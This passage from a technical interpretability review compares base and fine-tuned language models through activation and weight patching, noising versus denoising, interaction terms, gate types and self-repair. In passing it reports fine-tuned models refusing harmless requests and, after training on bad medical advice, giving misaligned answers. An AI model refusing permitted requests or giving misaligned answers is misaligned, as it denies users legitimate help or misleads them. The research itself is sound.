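Chaudhury (2025) argues in *Alignment Is Localized* that the difference between a base model and its tuned version is confined to a narrow range of layers. The study compares the 16-layer Llama-3.2-1B with its instruction-tuned version on 80 prompts. Each prompt comes with a response $y^+$ that human annotators preferred and a response $y^-$ they rejected, and the score is $\log p(y^+\mid x)-\log p(y^-\mid x)$. Chaudhury replaced the base model's hidden states with the tuned model's, one layer at a time. Replacing them at the middle layers raised the score most,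 while replacing them at early or late layers had little effect.

Chaudhury then measured the distance between the two models' activations at every layer and used LASSO regression to predict the gain from patching from the 16 distances. LASSO penalises the total size of the coefficients, which pushes most of them to exactly zero. Only layer 8 had a nonzero coefficient, −0.18. Chaudhury also replaced the tuned activations at layer 9 with an approximation built from their four leading directions. The mean effect was 161.6, compared with 160.3 for the full activations. Chaudhury concludes that alignment from preference training is localised in the middle layers and needs only a few directions.

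The evidence is too weak for that conclusion. It comes from one pair of small models, and swapping the whole layer 8 activation also transfers the effects of all earlier layers. It is also puzzling that swaps at late layers and the reverse swap had little effect. If the swap replaced the full state at every position, a swap near the output should nearly reproduce the tuned model, and the reverse swap should nearly reproduce the base model. Perhaps the patch covered only some token positions, or the middle-layer hybrids scored far outside the range of both models. The paper doesn't specify the positions, and it reports raw changes in log probability instead of fractions of the gap between the models. Patching in random noise had almost no effect, so disruption alone probably doesn't explain the gains.

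The regression does not support the claim either. A negative coefficient means that the gain was smaller for prompts on which the models differed more at layer 8. If the difference at layer 8 produced the gain, we would expect the opposite. LASSO also tends to keep one of several correlated predictors and drop the rest. Distances at neighbouring layers are likely to be correlated, since each residual state includes the one before it, so the choice of layer 8 over 7 or 9 may be nearly arbitrary.

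The four-direction experiment decomposes the tuned model's activations rather than the difference between the models, so the leading directions may have nothing to do with preference training. The paper reports the variance these directions capture as about 15% in the text but 0.986 in a table. It also describes the tuned model as the product of supervised fine-tuning in one place but labels it "DPO" (direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse responses) in another. The study therefore can't show that any difference it found came from preference training.

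### Swapping at chosen positions in the text

A researcher can also swap activations at only certain tokens to find where in the prompt the changed information is held. Laubrock asked six base models and their post-trained versions whether German texts came from a human or an AI. Simple classifiers that read the models' activations separated the two kinds of text well, but the models' own answers did not, and post-training made the answers worse on average. Two of the models, OLMo 2 7B and Apertus 1.5 8B, had public checkpoints from before and after supervised fine-tuning. Laubrock stitched these checkpoints together and traced the change to weights in the early layers.

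Swapping states by token position gave a different result. From the middle of the network onwards, swapping the states at tokens after the text, such as those of the question, transferred the change from one checkpoint to the other, but swapping the states at the text's own tokens did not. The two results are compatible because the early layers' weights changed, and the effect of that change was present at the later tokens by the middle of the network. A researcher who had swapped only middle-layer states might have concluded that training had changed the middle layers.

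*KV-Cache Patching* (Loos and Eberle, 2026) separates how a model reads a prompt from how it writes the answer. Attention heads access earlier tokens through two vectors per token, a key and a value, which the model stores in a cache. Loos and Eberle had a base model write its answer using the tuned model's cache, and vice versa. They tested 12 behaviours in three models of up to 8 billion parameters, fine-tuned with LoRA, which trains a small addition to the weights.

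Habits of response, such as always answering in German or refusing harmless requests, mostly transferred to the base model with the tuned model's cache, and mostly disappeared when the tuned model used the base model's cache. Broader dispositions partly transferred. After training on bad medical advice, Qwen2.5-7B gave misaligned answers 7.2% of the time, while the base model gave none. The base model gave such answers 4.8% of the time when it used the tuned model's cache for both prompt and answer. Skills such as extracting records in JSON format generally did not transfer. A few positions accounted for most of the effect, mainly system prompt and chat template tokens, which are identical in every training example.

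Loos and Eberle describe the transferable behaviours as being in the cache and the others as being in the weights. This distinction is about when the changed weights matter, because the tuned model's weights also produced the cache. A behaviour that transfers with the cache comes from weight changes that act while the model reads the prompt. The split also depends on the training, as the tuned models relied less on their own cache with higher learning rates or full fine-tuning.

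### Weight Patching

Swapping the weights of a single component avoids bringing in the effects of the other model's earlier layers. Sun and colleagues call this Weight Patching and apply it mainly to three base models and their instruction-tuned versions: Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-2-13B. Their components are individual attention heads and MLP neurons. The smallest of the three models has 672 heads and about 229,000 neurons.

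They first had to decide which weights belong to a component. An attention head uses four matrices. The query and key matrices determine which tokens it attends to, the value matrix determines what it reads from them, and the output matrix determines what it writes to the residual stream. A neuron in these models has two sets of incoming weights, called gate and up, whose results it multiplies together, and one set of outgoing weights, called down. The parameter slices that Sun and colleagues replace are

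$$\Theta_{\text{head}}=\{W_Q,\,W_O\},\qquad \Theta_{\text{neuron}}=\{W_{\text{gate}},\,W_{\text{up}},\,W_{\text{down}}\}$$

where each symbol stands for that component's part of the matrix. They leave out a head's key and value weights because in many recent models several heads share them, so replacing them would alter a whole group. This choice has a cost. If training wrote a behaviour into the key or value matrices, no test of a single component would find it. It also favours neurons in any comparison with heads, because a neuron receives all its tuned weights and a head receives only some.

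The score measures whether the model has internally registered an instruction. Sun and colleagues took six tasks from IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a program can check, such as avoiding commas or writing only in capital letters. They ran the tuned model on prompts with the instruction ($x_i^+$) and without it ($x_i^-$), and averaged the difference in the residual state at a fixed token position:

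$$v_\ell=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[h_\ell(x_i^+;M_1)-h_\ell(x_i^-;M_1)\big]$$

They did this for each layer, added the resulting direction to the base model's activations, and kept the layer where adding it best restored the behaviour. That was layer 17 of 28 in the 3B model, 20 of 32 in the 8B model and 27 of 40 in the 13B model. They call the chosen direction, $v$, the anchor. The other IFEval tasks gave directions too weak to use, so the findings apply to instructions that a single direction represents well.

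The anchor score of a model is the similarity between its residual state at that layer and the anchor, $F_a(M,x)=\mathrm{sim}(h_a(x;M),v)$. With $G(x)=F_a(M_1,x)-F_a(M_0,x)$ for the gap between the models, the normalised restoration of a component $c$ is

$$E_w(c)=\mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{F_a(M_0^{c\leftarrow 1},x)-F_a(M_0,x)}{G(x)}\right]$$

where $M_0^{c\leftarrow 1}$ is the base model with the tuned weights for $c$. Because the division happens separately for each input, inputs on which the two models barely differ can have a large influence on the average.

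Testing every neuron this way is slow. On three consumer graphics cards it took about 25 hours for the 3B model and 20 days for the 13B model. Sun and colleagues therefore also estimate the effect from the gradient, which gives the rate at which the score changes with each weight:

$$F_a(M_0^{c\leftarrow 1},x)-F_a(M_0,x)\approx\sum_{p\in\Theta_c}(\theta_{1,p}-\theta_{0,p})\,\frac{\partial F_a(M_0,x)}{\partial\theta_p}$$

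They divide this estimate by $G(x)$ and average it as before. Computing it took 6 seconds for the 3B model and 28 seconds for the 13B model. The estimated and exact methods agreed on about two thirds of the top 20 heads in every model. They agreed on 80% of the top 1,000 neurons in the 3B model, but only 49% in the 13B model. The estimate is useful for choosing candidates, but exact swaps are needed to confirm them.

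### From source to routing to execution

Sun and colleagues ran activation swaps and weight swaps with the same anchor score, and the two methods identified different components. On the capital-letters task, activation swaps favoured attention heads in the middle layers, while weight swaps favoured neurons in early layers. Ablating a few of the middle-layer heads sharply reduced performance, but restoring them in the base model recovered little of it. Restoring the early neurons recovered much more.

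The researchers interpret this as a process with three stages. The signal starts in early neurons, where training stored the response to the instruction in the weights. Middle-layer heads then gather this signal and pass it on. The evidence for this role is that these heads attend to the instruction more than the same heads in the base model do. Finally, later neurons carry out the instruction by changing which words the model produces.

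To connect the first two stages, Sun and colleagues started from the top 20 heads and looked for neurons whose weight changes would supply what each head needs. Weight swaps had also picked out 34% to 37% of these neurons on average, and 54% to 57% for the best-matching head. This is far above chance, given the hundreds of thousands of candidate neurons. But the tracing method multiplies the same weight changes used in the swaps by gradients of the same score, so the two sets of neurons would overlap somewhat anyway.

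The last stage is partly a matter of definition, because components after the anchor layer can't affect the anchor score. Sun and colleagues therefore classify them as execution and score them by how closely they bring the base model's next-word probabilities to the tuned model's. The contrast between heads and neurons is an experimental result, though the incomplete slices for heads may exaggerate it. Which neurons matter also varies by task. When the researchers restored the top 2,000 early neurons for one instruction, recovery was usually strongest on that instruction.

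Behaviour provides a more direct test of the locations than the anchor score. Sun and colleagues copied the top 5% of heads and neurons into the base model, which recovered a substantial part of the instruction following. Sets chosen by weight swaps consistently did better than those chosen by activation swaps. This supports the idea that weight swaps are better at finding the changes that produce a behaviour.

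### A test through model merging

If weight swaps find the right components, they should also help to combine models. Sun and colleagues took three specialists trained from Llama-2-13B, for instructions, mathematics and code. For every component they gave each specialist $k$ a share proportional to its restoration score $s_k(c)$, counting negative scores as zero:

$$\theta_c=\theta_{0,c}+\sum_k\alpha_k(c)\,(\theta_{k,c}-\theta_{0,c}),\qquad \alpha_k(c)=\frac{\max(s_k(c),0)}{\sum_m\max(s_m(c),0)}$$

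If no specialist had a positive score for a component, they averaged the specialists equally. They compared the merged models with those from six other merging methods on six benchmarks: two for code, two for mathematics, one for general knowledge, and IFEval. The table gives the average scores with and without IFEval.

| Specialists merged | Weight Patching, all six | Best rival, all six | Weight Patching, without IFEval | Best rival, without IFEval |
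|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code and instructions | 37.8 | 34.5 | 34.5 | 34.8 |
| Code and mathematics | 33.2 | 33.7 | 34.9 | 35.7 |
| Instructions and mathematics | 37.7 | 36.7 | 37.6 | 37.9 |
| All three | 37.8 | 37.0 | 36.9 | 38.1 |

Weight Patching has the best overall average in three of the four combinations, but a rival method leads in all four when IFEval is excluded from the average. The localisation experiments also took their tasks from IFEval. The largest gain is hard to explain by the method preserving the components it located, because the merger of code and instructions scored 54.0 on IFEval, while the instruction specialist alone scored only 35.5. The merging results suggest that the component scores are useful for instruction following, but they are weak evidence that the method locates capabilities in general.

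### What each swap can answer

| Swap | Question it answers | Typical misreading |
|---|---|---|
| Activation of one component or group | Does its output in the tuned model restore the behaviour in the base model? | Training changed this component's weights. |
| Whole residual state after a layer | How much of the change have the layers up to this point already produced? | Training made the change at the layer with the highest value. |
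| Residual state or cache at chosen tokens | At which tokens is the changed information available to later steps? | The behaviour is in the cache, so the weights don't matter. |
| All the weights of the later layers | Does the late change work after the base model's earlier layers, or does it need the tuned ones? | The later layers contain the whole behaviour. |
| Weights of one component | Does its own change help to produce the signal when everything else stays as in the base model? | A component with a low score plays no part in the change. |
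| Gradient estimate of a weight swap | Which components should an exact swap test? | The ranking is itself a causal result. |

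## Choosing the direction of the swap when components are redundant

Most of the swaps in the previous section were denoising swaps, from the fine-tuned model into the base model. Sun and colleagues, for example, score both their activation swaps and their weight swaps in this direction. Noising, the reverse swap, can give a very different result for the same component $c$. The two effects are

$$D(c)=F(M_0^{c\leftarrow 1})-F(M_0),\qquad N(c)=F(M_1)-F(M_1^{c\leftarrow 0})$$

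$D$ and $N$ differ if the effect of $c$ depends on the other components, even though both measurements exchange $c$ between the same two models. A researcher measures $D$ with every other component in its base state, and $N$ with every other component in its tuned state.

### Two changed components

Suppose fine-tuning changed only two components, A and B, and raised the score from 0 to 1. Heimersheim and Nanda use logic gates to explain how two components can work together inside one model, and the same cases arise when we compare two models.

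In the OR case, inserting either the tuned A or the tuned B alone into the base model raises the score to 1, so denoising attributes the whole gap to each. Reverting either one alone in the tuned model doesn't change the score, because the other is still enough to keep it at 1. Noising therefore gives 0 for both.

In the AND case, the behaviour needs both changes. Inserting only one into the base model (denoising) does not produce the behaviour, so each component scores 0. Reverting only one in the tuned model (noising) removes the behaviour, so each component scores 1. If the two effects add instead, each component scores 0.5 in either direction.

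| How A and B combine | Base | Base with tuned A | Tuned with base A | Tuned | Denoising A | Noising A | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| AND | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| Sum | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

Noising alone therefore misses an OR pair, and denoising alone misses an AND pair. The middle-layer heads in Sun and colleagues' capital-letters task resemble the AND case because ablating them had a much larger effect than restoring them.

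Successful denoising shows that the copied activations are sufficient, but not that the model needs them. In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026), copying a fine-tuned model's activations into the base model along 16 directions at layer 18 recovered about 91% to 94% of the tuned model's performance. The tuned model might still do well without those directions, and testing that would require the opposite swap. *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026) draws this distinction within a single model, using denoising to trace one copying task mainly to the attention in layer 2 and another mainly to an MLP. It calls these the primary routes, not the only ones, because both parts keep some capacity to solve either task.

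The table assumes that A and B work in parallel, or that the researcher swaps weights. If A feeds B, swapping activations gives a different pattern. B's tuned activation already contains A's contribution, so copying B alone restores the full score, while copying A alone restores nothing. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron turns the combination into "Prize". Denoising finds only the neuron, while noising also finds the head and both word embeddings. Denoising activations thus tends to find a cross-section of the circuit, a set of components that all the relevant information passes through. The Value Fetcher heads that restored Llama-7B's full accuracy at tracking objects in boxes may be such a cross-section.

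Noising also differs from ablation. Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, proves this for a simplified network whose components add fixed vectors to the residual stream and whose score is a linear readout. Patching a component changes the score by the difference between its original and patched-in contributions. Ablating it changes the score by its whole contribution, and neither change bounds the other. Suppose a component adds 3 to the score in the base model and 4 in the tuned one. In the tuned model, reverting the component lowers the score by 1 and setting it to zero lowers the score by 4, but only the drop of 1 comes from the difference between the models.

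### Computing the interaction from four runs

The gap between the two directions measures how much the component's effect depends on everything else:

$$I(c)=N(c)-D(c)=F(M_1)-F(M_0^{c\leftarrow 1})-F(M_1^{c\leftarrow 0})+F(M_0)$$

This is the tuned model's score, minus the base model's score with the component inserted, minus the tuned model's score with the component reverted, plus the base model's score. For the OR pair it is $1-1-1+0=-1$, for the AND pair $1-0-0+0=+1$, and for the additive pair $1-0.5-0.5+0=0$. The interaction $C$ for late layers in the previous section is the same quantity, with a block of layers in place of a single component.

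Rearranging the formula shows where the interaction fits in the total gap $G$:

$$G=D(c)+\big[F(M_1^{c\leftarrow 0})-F(M_0)\big]+I(c)$$

The first term is the improvement from the component alone, the second is the improvement from all the other changes without it, and the third is the rest of the gap. In the OR case the gap is $1+1-1$, because the first two terms count the same improvement twice. In the AND case it is $0+0+1$, so the whole improvement depends on the combination and we can't assign it to either part.

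### How large interactions are inside one model

*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) analyses the formula for two inputs to one model, a clean prompt on which the model shows the behaviour and a corrupted prompt that lacks the relevant information. Denoising measures the effect that flows only through the patched component, which the paper calls the pure indirect effect. Noising measures that effect plus the interaction. Most circuit searches use noising, so they rank components by the sum without reporting the interaction separately.

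Their second result bounds the size of the interaction. Let $z'$ be the residual stream on the corrupted prompt at the point where the component writes. Switching to the clean prompt changes the component's output by $\delta_M$ and the rest of the stream at that point by $\delta_B$. Let $\Psi$ be the function that the rest of the network computes, from the stream to the score. The four runs evaluate $\Psi$ at the corners of a parallelogram:

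$$I=\Psi(z'+\delta_M+\delta_B)-\Psi(z'+\delta_M)-\Psi(z'+\delta_B)+\Psi(z')$$

If $\Psi$ is linear on this parallelogram, apart from a constant, the four terms cancel. Any remainder comes from curvature, and

$$|I|\leq\lVert\delta_M\rVert\,\lVert\delta_B\rVert\,\max_z\lVert\nabla^2\Psi(z)\rVert$$

where $\nabla^2\Psi$ is the matrix of second derivatives and $z$ ranges over the parallelogram. The interaction must be small if the component barely changes, if the rest of the stream barely changes, or if the later layers respond almost linearly.

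This explains why the two directions agree for some tasks and not for others. Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked all the attention heads using each direction and computed the rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. In GPT-2 small, the correlation was 0.996 for subject-verb agreement, where the prompts differ only in whether one word is singular or plural. For indirect object identification (IOI), it was 0.919 when the corrupted prompt only exchanged the names, but 0.509 when it replaced them all with new names, none of which appeared twice. In larger models, the correlation fell to 0.15 for that second version of IOI in GPT-2 medium, and to 0.10 in GPT-2 XL for a task about years (completing "The war lasted from the year 1517 to the year 15" with a later year).

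Using very similar prompts suppresses the interaction, but it also hides components that contribute mainly through interactions. For example, noising with exchanged names would leave all four induction heads (which help detect the repeated name) out of the top 26, while one of them ranks second when the names are replaced.

Synthetic benchmarks can also make the problem look smaller than it is. Researchers often test circuit-finding methods on transformers that a tool called Tracr has compiled from known programs, because the correct circuit is then known. In 99 of the 129 compiled programs that Vaidyanathan and colleagues checked, the interaction was essentially zero for every component and input pair. Tracr stores each variable in its own part of the residual stream, so most effects are additive. A method that works well on these models may do badly on a trained one.

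### The interactions in the IOI circuit

The IOI circuit in GPT-2 small shows what each direction misses. The table gives the effects of five heads on the logit difference, averaged over 1,000 prompt pairs in which the corrupted prompt replaces all the names. Rank 1 is the most helpful of the 144 heads.

| Head | Role | Denoising (rank) | Noising (rank) | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Name mover | +2.575 (1) | +0.294 (12) | −2.281 |
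| 9.6 | Name mover | +1.085 (2) | −0.473 (142) | −1.558 |
| 8.6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 (133) | +1.214 (1) | +1.236 |
| 5.5 | Induction | +0.020 (19) | +1.082 (2) | +1.062 |
| 10.7 | Negative name mover | −1.614 (144) | −1.249 (144) | +0.365 |

Denoising ranks the name movers highest because each can supply much of the answer alone. Noising makes them look much less important, since removing one leaves other heads that still promote the right name. Self-repair, in which later components respond differently after a removal, can further reduce their apparent importance. Under noising alone, head 9.6 even appears to harm the task. The S-inhibition and induction heads show the opposite pattern. Restoring one of them in a corrupted run has almost no effect because the heads it works with still carry the wrong information, but corrupting one in a clean run does considerable damage.

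Interactions can also make a larger ablation do less damage than a smaller one. Replacing the outputs of the circuit's 26 heads with their values on the corrupted prompt lowered the logit difference by 4.75. Doing this to all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68, and the drop was smaller on 860 of the 1,000 prompt pairs. The other 118 heads help when the circuit is intact, and ablating them alone lowers the logit difference by 1.44. But once the circuit is ablated, they push towards the wrong name, so ablating them too raises the logit difference by about 1.08. A search that adds components to a set until the damage stops growing could therefore stop too early or include the wrong heads.

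### What carries over to two models

Vaidyanathan and colleagues' theorem is about two inputs to one model. The four-run arithmetic also applies to two models on the same input, because it only adds and subtracts four scores. But the causal interpretation changes, because the later layers have different weights in the two models.

Let $h_0$ and $h_1$ be the component's outputs in the base and tuned models, $r_0$ and $r_1$ the rest of the residual stream at that point, and $\Psi_0$ and $\Psi_1$ the remaining layers. For an activation swap, the interaction is

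$$I=\big[\Psi_1(r_1+h_1)-\Psi_1(r_1+h_0)\big]-\big[\Psi_0(r_0+h_1)-\Psi_0(r_0+h_0)\big]$$

Linear later layers no longer guarantee zero interaction. If $\Psi_0$ and $\Psi_1$ are linear with slopes $w_0$ and $w_1$, the interaction equals $(w_1-w_0)\cdot(h_1-h_0)$, which vanishes only if training did not change the relevant slopes. In the previous section's example, fine-tuning changed two multipliers from 2 and 5 to 4 and 10. Copying the first component's tuned activation into the base model adds 10 to the output, and reverting it in the tuned model removes 20. The interaction is therefore 10, even though both networks are linear.

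A positive interaction between two models may therefore mean only that the later layers learned to respond more strongly to what this component writes. A negative one may mean that they learned to respond less, even if no second component does the same job. Two extra runs can separate these explanations from curvature. The researcher feeds the base model's residual stream into the tuned model's later layers, once with the component's tuned output and once with its base output:

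$$E=\Psi_1(r_0+h_1)-\Psi_1(r_0+h_0)$$

Then $N-E$ is an interaction inside the tuned model's later layers, and the curvature bound applies to it. The difference $E-D$ comes from the change in those layers' weights. In the example, $E$ is 20, so $N-E$ is zero and the changed weights account for all of the interaction. These two runs are hybrids of the kind Laubrock used, so it is worth checking that they still predict ordinary text.

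Weight swaps are easier to interpret. Each component has either its old or its new weights, and a positive interaction means that this component's change contributes more once all the other changes are in place. Those include changes in later layers, so the interaction does not identify which other change is responsible.

Interactions can be large enough to matter even though fine-tuning changes the weights so little, as they are in the late layers in *Same Targets, Different Computation*.

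### Sorting connections into AND, OR and ADDER gates

*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) combines both directions to sort the parts of a circuit by how they work together. It also compares two inputs to one model, and it analyzes edges, the connections that carry one component's output to another's input. A receiving component and its incoming edges can form an AND gate, an OR gate or an ADDER gate. In an ADDER gate, the inputs contribute independently.

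They build all three gates in a one-layer transformer. In the AND and OR gates, two heads each output 1 when active, and the result is a function of their sum $x$. The AND gate computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x-1)$, which is 1 only if both heads are active. The OR gate computes $1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, which is 1 if at least one head is active. In the ADDER gate, the heads output 1 and 1.5 and the function is $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$, so the result is 2.5 if both are active and the remaining head's own value if only one is.

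Most automated circuit searches use noising, which makes them miss one or both edges of an OR gate. A greedy search tests edges one at a time and removes those that seem unimportant. It removes the first OR edge without any loss, then keeps the second because it has become essential, so which edge survives depends on the order of the search. A search that trains a mask over all the edges also keeps only one of the two, depending on the mask's starting values. A gradient estimate scores each edge with all the others still in place, so it misses both.

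A circuit with only one edge per OR gate is incomplete, because the missing edge keeps the behaviour going after a researcher removes the circuit. Chen and colleagues therefore run the search in both directions and compare the two resulting circuits:

- Edges that only noising finds are AND edges.
- Edges that only denoising finds are OR edges.
- Edges that both find are ADDER edges.

The two circuits need to be about the same size. If the noising circuit is much larger, it will contain many ADDER edges that the denoising circuit leaves out, and the comparison will wrongly label them AND. But if the circuits are exactly the same size, the comparison will find equal numbers of AND and OR edges whatever the model's real structure, because the circuits share their ADDER edges. The proportions of the gates are therefore poor evidence about the model.

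On IOI, the labels match what researchers already knew about the heads. AND gates mostly combined inputs from heads with different functions, and OR gates mostly received inputs from heads with the same function. For example, several induction heads fed the same S-inhibition head through an OR gate. ADDER gates contributed the most to the output.

Chen and colleagues tested the combined search on IOI and two other tasks in GPT-2 small, with circuits of 100 to 5,000 edges. Removing a circuit found by combining both directions reduced task performance more than removing an equally large circuit found by noising alone, so the combined circuits were more complete. They also varied less between random seeds, but reproduced the full model's output about as well as the circuits found by noising alone. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the benefit so far is mainly theoretical. Researchers have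 more reason to use the combined search to remove a behaviour than to find a small circuit that reproduces it.

### How the choice of score creates interactions

An interaction can also come from the score alone. Suppose two components each add 4 to the logit difference, regardless of what the other does, and only two answers are possible. Measured in logit difference, each component has an effect of 4 in both swap directions, and the interaction is 0.

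Suppose we measure the probability of the right answer instead. If the base model's logit difference is −2, the probability rises from 0.12 to 0.88 with one component and to nearly 1 with both. Denoising gives 0.76, noising gives 0.12, and the interaction is −0.64, so the components look redundant. If the base model starts at −6, the probability rises from 0.002 to 0.12 and then to 0.88. Denoising gives 0.12, noising gives 0.76, and the interaction is +0.64, so the same components seem to depend on each other. The effect is even stronger with accuracy, which makes the first case look like a perfect OR gate and the second like a perfect AND gate.

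Khemais constructs a related example in which patching either of two components flips the model's decision, but ablating either one does not. Suppose the decision is positive when a sum exceeds zero. The sum consists of a constant of −1 plus the two components, which contribute 0.1 each in the first state and 2 each in the second, so the sums are −0.8 and 3. Patching either component from the second state into the first gives 1.1, which flips the decision. Ablating either component gives −0.9 in the first state and 1 in the second, so neither decision flips. The components look like backups for each other, although the sum has no interaction term and the model has no repair mechanism.

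Heimersheim and Nanda recommend the logit difference for exploring a model because components add to the residual stream and the logit difference is a nearly linear function of that stream. A component that adds 2 to a logit can raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. The log probability of the right answer works well until the model gives that answer a probability near 1, when the score can hardly rise further. Accuracy is better for finally checking whether a complete set of components restores the behaviour.

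Zhang and Nanda (2023) found in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* that using probability as the metric can miss harmful components entirely. On IOI prompts corrupted by exchanging names, the original right answer had an average probability of 0.03, so no component could lower it by more than that. Negative name mover 11.10 lowered it by 0.022, which was below the detection threshold. When they replaced all three names, the probability was only 0.0005, and the probability metric detected neither of the two negative name movers, while the logit difference still detected both. Zhang and Nanda tested only denoising, but noising has the corresponding problem when the probability is near 1, where a component can add a lot to the logit difference with almost no effect on the probability.

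The logit difference can also mislead in hybrids of two models. A base model that lacks the behaviour may give the wrong answer a much higher logit than the right one. A swap that only damages this model makes it less confident, which raises the logit difference and looks like partial success. Heimersheim and Nanda advise checking the two answers separately, since real progress should raise the right answer's log probability. KL divergence, which compares the whole distribution over next tokens, also penalises such damage, but it responds to many differences unrelated to the behaviour.

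Many comparisons of base and tuned models use rates, such as how often each model refuses a request. A rate averages yes-or-no outcomes, so it has the same thresholds as accuracy. It is better to measure interactions with the difference in log probability between a refusing and a complying response, and to keep the refusal rate for the final check.

### A procedure for redundant components

For a same-lineage pair, the steps are as follows.

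1. Choose a continuous score and run both models unmodified on every prompt.
2. For each candidate component, insert the tuned version into the base model and the base version into the tuned model. With $n$ candidates, this takes $2n+2$ runs per prompt, including the two unmodified runs.
3. Compute $D$, $N$ and $I$ for each prompt before averaging. In the IOI experiments, the pure effect varied so much between prompts that for 22 of the 26 circuit heads its standard deviation exceeded the size of its mean.
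4. Where $I$ is large, swap the component together with possible partners. If $D$ is much larger than $N$, look for components that can replace it. If $N$ is much larger than $D$, look for components that it needs.

For a pair of components, the joint test compares the effect of reverting both with the sum of the separate effects:

$$K(A,B)=N(\{A,B\})-N(A)-N(B)$$

The signs are the reverse of those for $I$. The OR pair gives $K=1-0-0=+1$ and the AND pair gives $K=1-1-1=-1$. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found a positive $K$ in GPT-2 small's circuit for the task about years. Ablating the layer 1 MLP lowered the score by 0.374, ablating the layer 2 MLP lowered it by 0.517, and ablating both lowered it by 1.107. This is 0.216 more than the sum of the separate drops, and the excess is damage that each MLP prevents when only the other is ablated.

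The joint test is necessary because $I$ compares a component with everything else at once. Three of the four backup heads that most resemble name movers have a negative $I$, but their joint effects with the name movers are close to zero, so they are partly redundant with other components. Head 10.2 has an $I$ of only −0.07, but its noising effect rises from 0.05 to 0.31 when the name movers are removed. The sign of $I$ can also mislead. It is positive for both induction head 5.5 and negative name mover 10.7, but their $K$ values with S-inhibition head 8.6 are −0.50 and +0.63, respectively.

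Testing every pair of GPT-2 small's 144 heads would take 10,296 joint swaps, but testing every pair among 20 candidates would take only 190. Researchers can choose partners by their known function, by layer, or by conditional co-ablation, which removes one component and then measures the others again. Zhang and Nanda recommend testing single layers before groups. When they restored windows of 3, 5 and 10 neighbouring MLP layers in GPT-2 XL, the peak effect was 1.4 to 1.75 times the sum of the single-layer effects. This joint effect doesn't show that any one layer in the window is important. The experiment used probability as its score, which may account for part of the excess over the sum.

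Swapping single components can miss some groups in both directions. Suppose training changed three components and any two of them are enough to produce the tuned behavior. Inserting one into the base model or reverting one in the tuned model then has no effect, so $D$, $N$ and $I$ are all zero for each component. With weight swaps, the effects of single components would add up to the whole gap if there were no interactions. If the sums of $D$ and $N$ both fall well short of the gap, researchers need to test groups, even though no single component has a large interaction.

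## Why removing a component can show too small an effect

In GPT-2 small's IOI circuit, noising made name mover 9.9 look far less important than denoising did. Removing the head can have a smaller effect than its full contribution only if something after it changes when it is removed. The presence of other name movers isn't enough to explain the difference. Contributions to the logits add, so if the other heads kept contributing fixed amounts, removing 9.9 would still take away everything it contributed.

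### Direct effect, total effect and the gap between them

A component's direct effect on a token's logit is what it writes towards that token in the residual stream, not counting any information it supplies to later components. Let $a$ be the component's output, $w_t$ the row of the output matrix for token $t$, and $S$ the number by which the final normalisation divides the residual stream. The component's direct contribution to the token's logit is then

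$$d=\frac{w_t\cdot a}{S}$$

The total effect of an ablation is the change in the logit when a researcher replaces $a$ and lets every later component recompute its output. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define self-repair as the difference between this change and the change in the component's own direct contribution:

$$\text{self-repair}=\big(\ell_t^{\text{ablated}}-\ell_t^{\text{clean}}\big)-\big(\tilde d-d\big)$$

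where $\ell_t$ is the logit of the token and $\tilde d$ is the direct contribution of the replacement output. In their example, a head has a direct effect of 0.5 and the replacement contributes about nothing. The logit should fall by 0.5 but falls by only 0.2, so self-repair is $-0.2-(-0.5)=0.3$.

The difference is negative when later components work worse without the removed component's output, which Rushing and Nanda call breakage. A single ablation can cause both repair and breakage. If later components restore 1 logit through repair and lose 1 logit through breakage, the formula gives zero, and the removed component appears to have only a direct effect.

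### The hydra effect

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) measured direct and total effects for every layer of a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They used 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as the sport Honus Wagner played, and tracked the logit of the intact model's top-ranked token. To ablate an attention or MLP layer, they replaced its output at the last token with its output on 15 other prompts from the same set.

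For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although one would expect it to be at least as large because an ablation also deprives later layers of input. On one prompt, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute much more to the answer, while the other attention layers barely changed. McGrath and colleagues named this the hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads to replace severed ones. They also found that late MLP layers normally lower the logit of the leading token, but lower it less after an ablation.

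These two responses can look identical in an ablation experiment. Suppose a component contributes 2 to a logit. If a later MLP always subtracts whatever the component wrote, the two together contribute 0, and removing the component leaves the sum at 0. If a backup instead outputs nothing until the component is removed and then supplies 2, the sum stays at 2. The total effect is zero in both cases, even though the component's signal never reached the output in the first case and supplied the entire contribution of 2 in the second.

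To measure the size of the response, McGrath and colleagues summed the changes in the direct contributions of all later layers and compared the total with the direct effect of the ablated attention layer. The relationship was strongest at layer 23 of 32, where compensation explained 92% of the variance in the later layers' changes. Almost all of the response at layer 23 came from MLPs that subtracted less, so the 92% figure is not evidence of backup attention layers. Repair was strongest at the middle layers, where it restored about 70% of the lost logit.

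Wang and colleagues suggested that backup heads arise from dropout, which disables random parts of a network during training. DeepMind trained this model without dropout, so dropout isn't necessary for self-repair. McGrath and colleagues speculate that training may occasionally break components and so favor networks that can work without them, but they did not test this.

### From copy suppression to single heads

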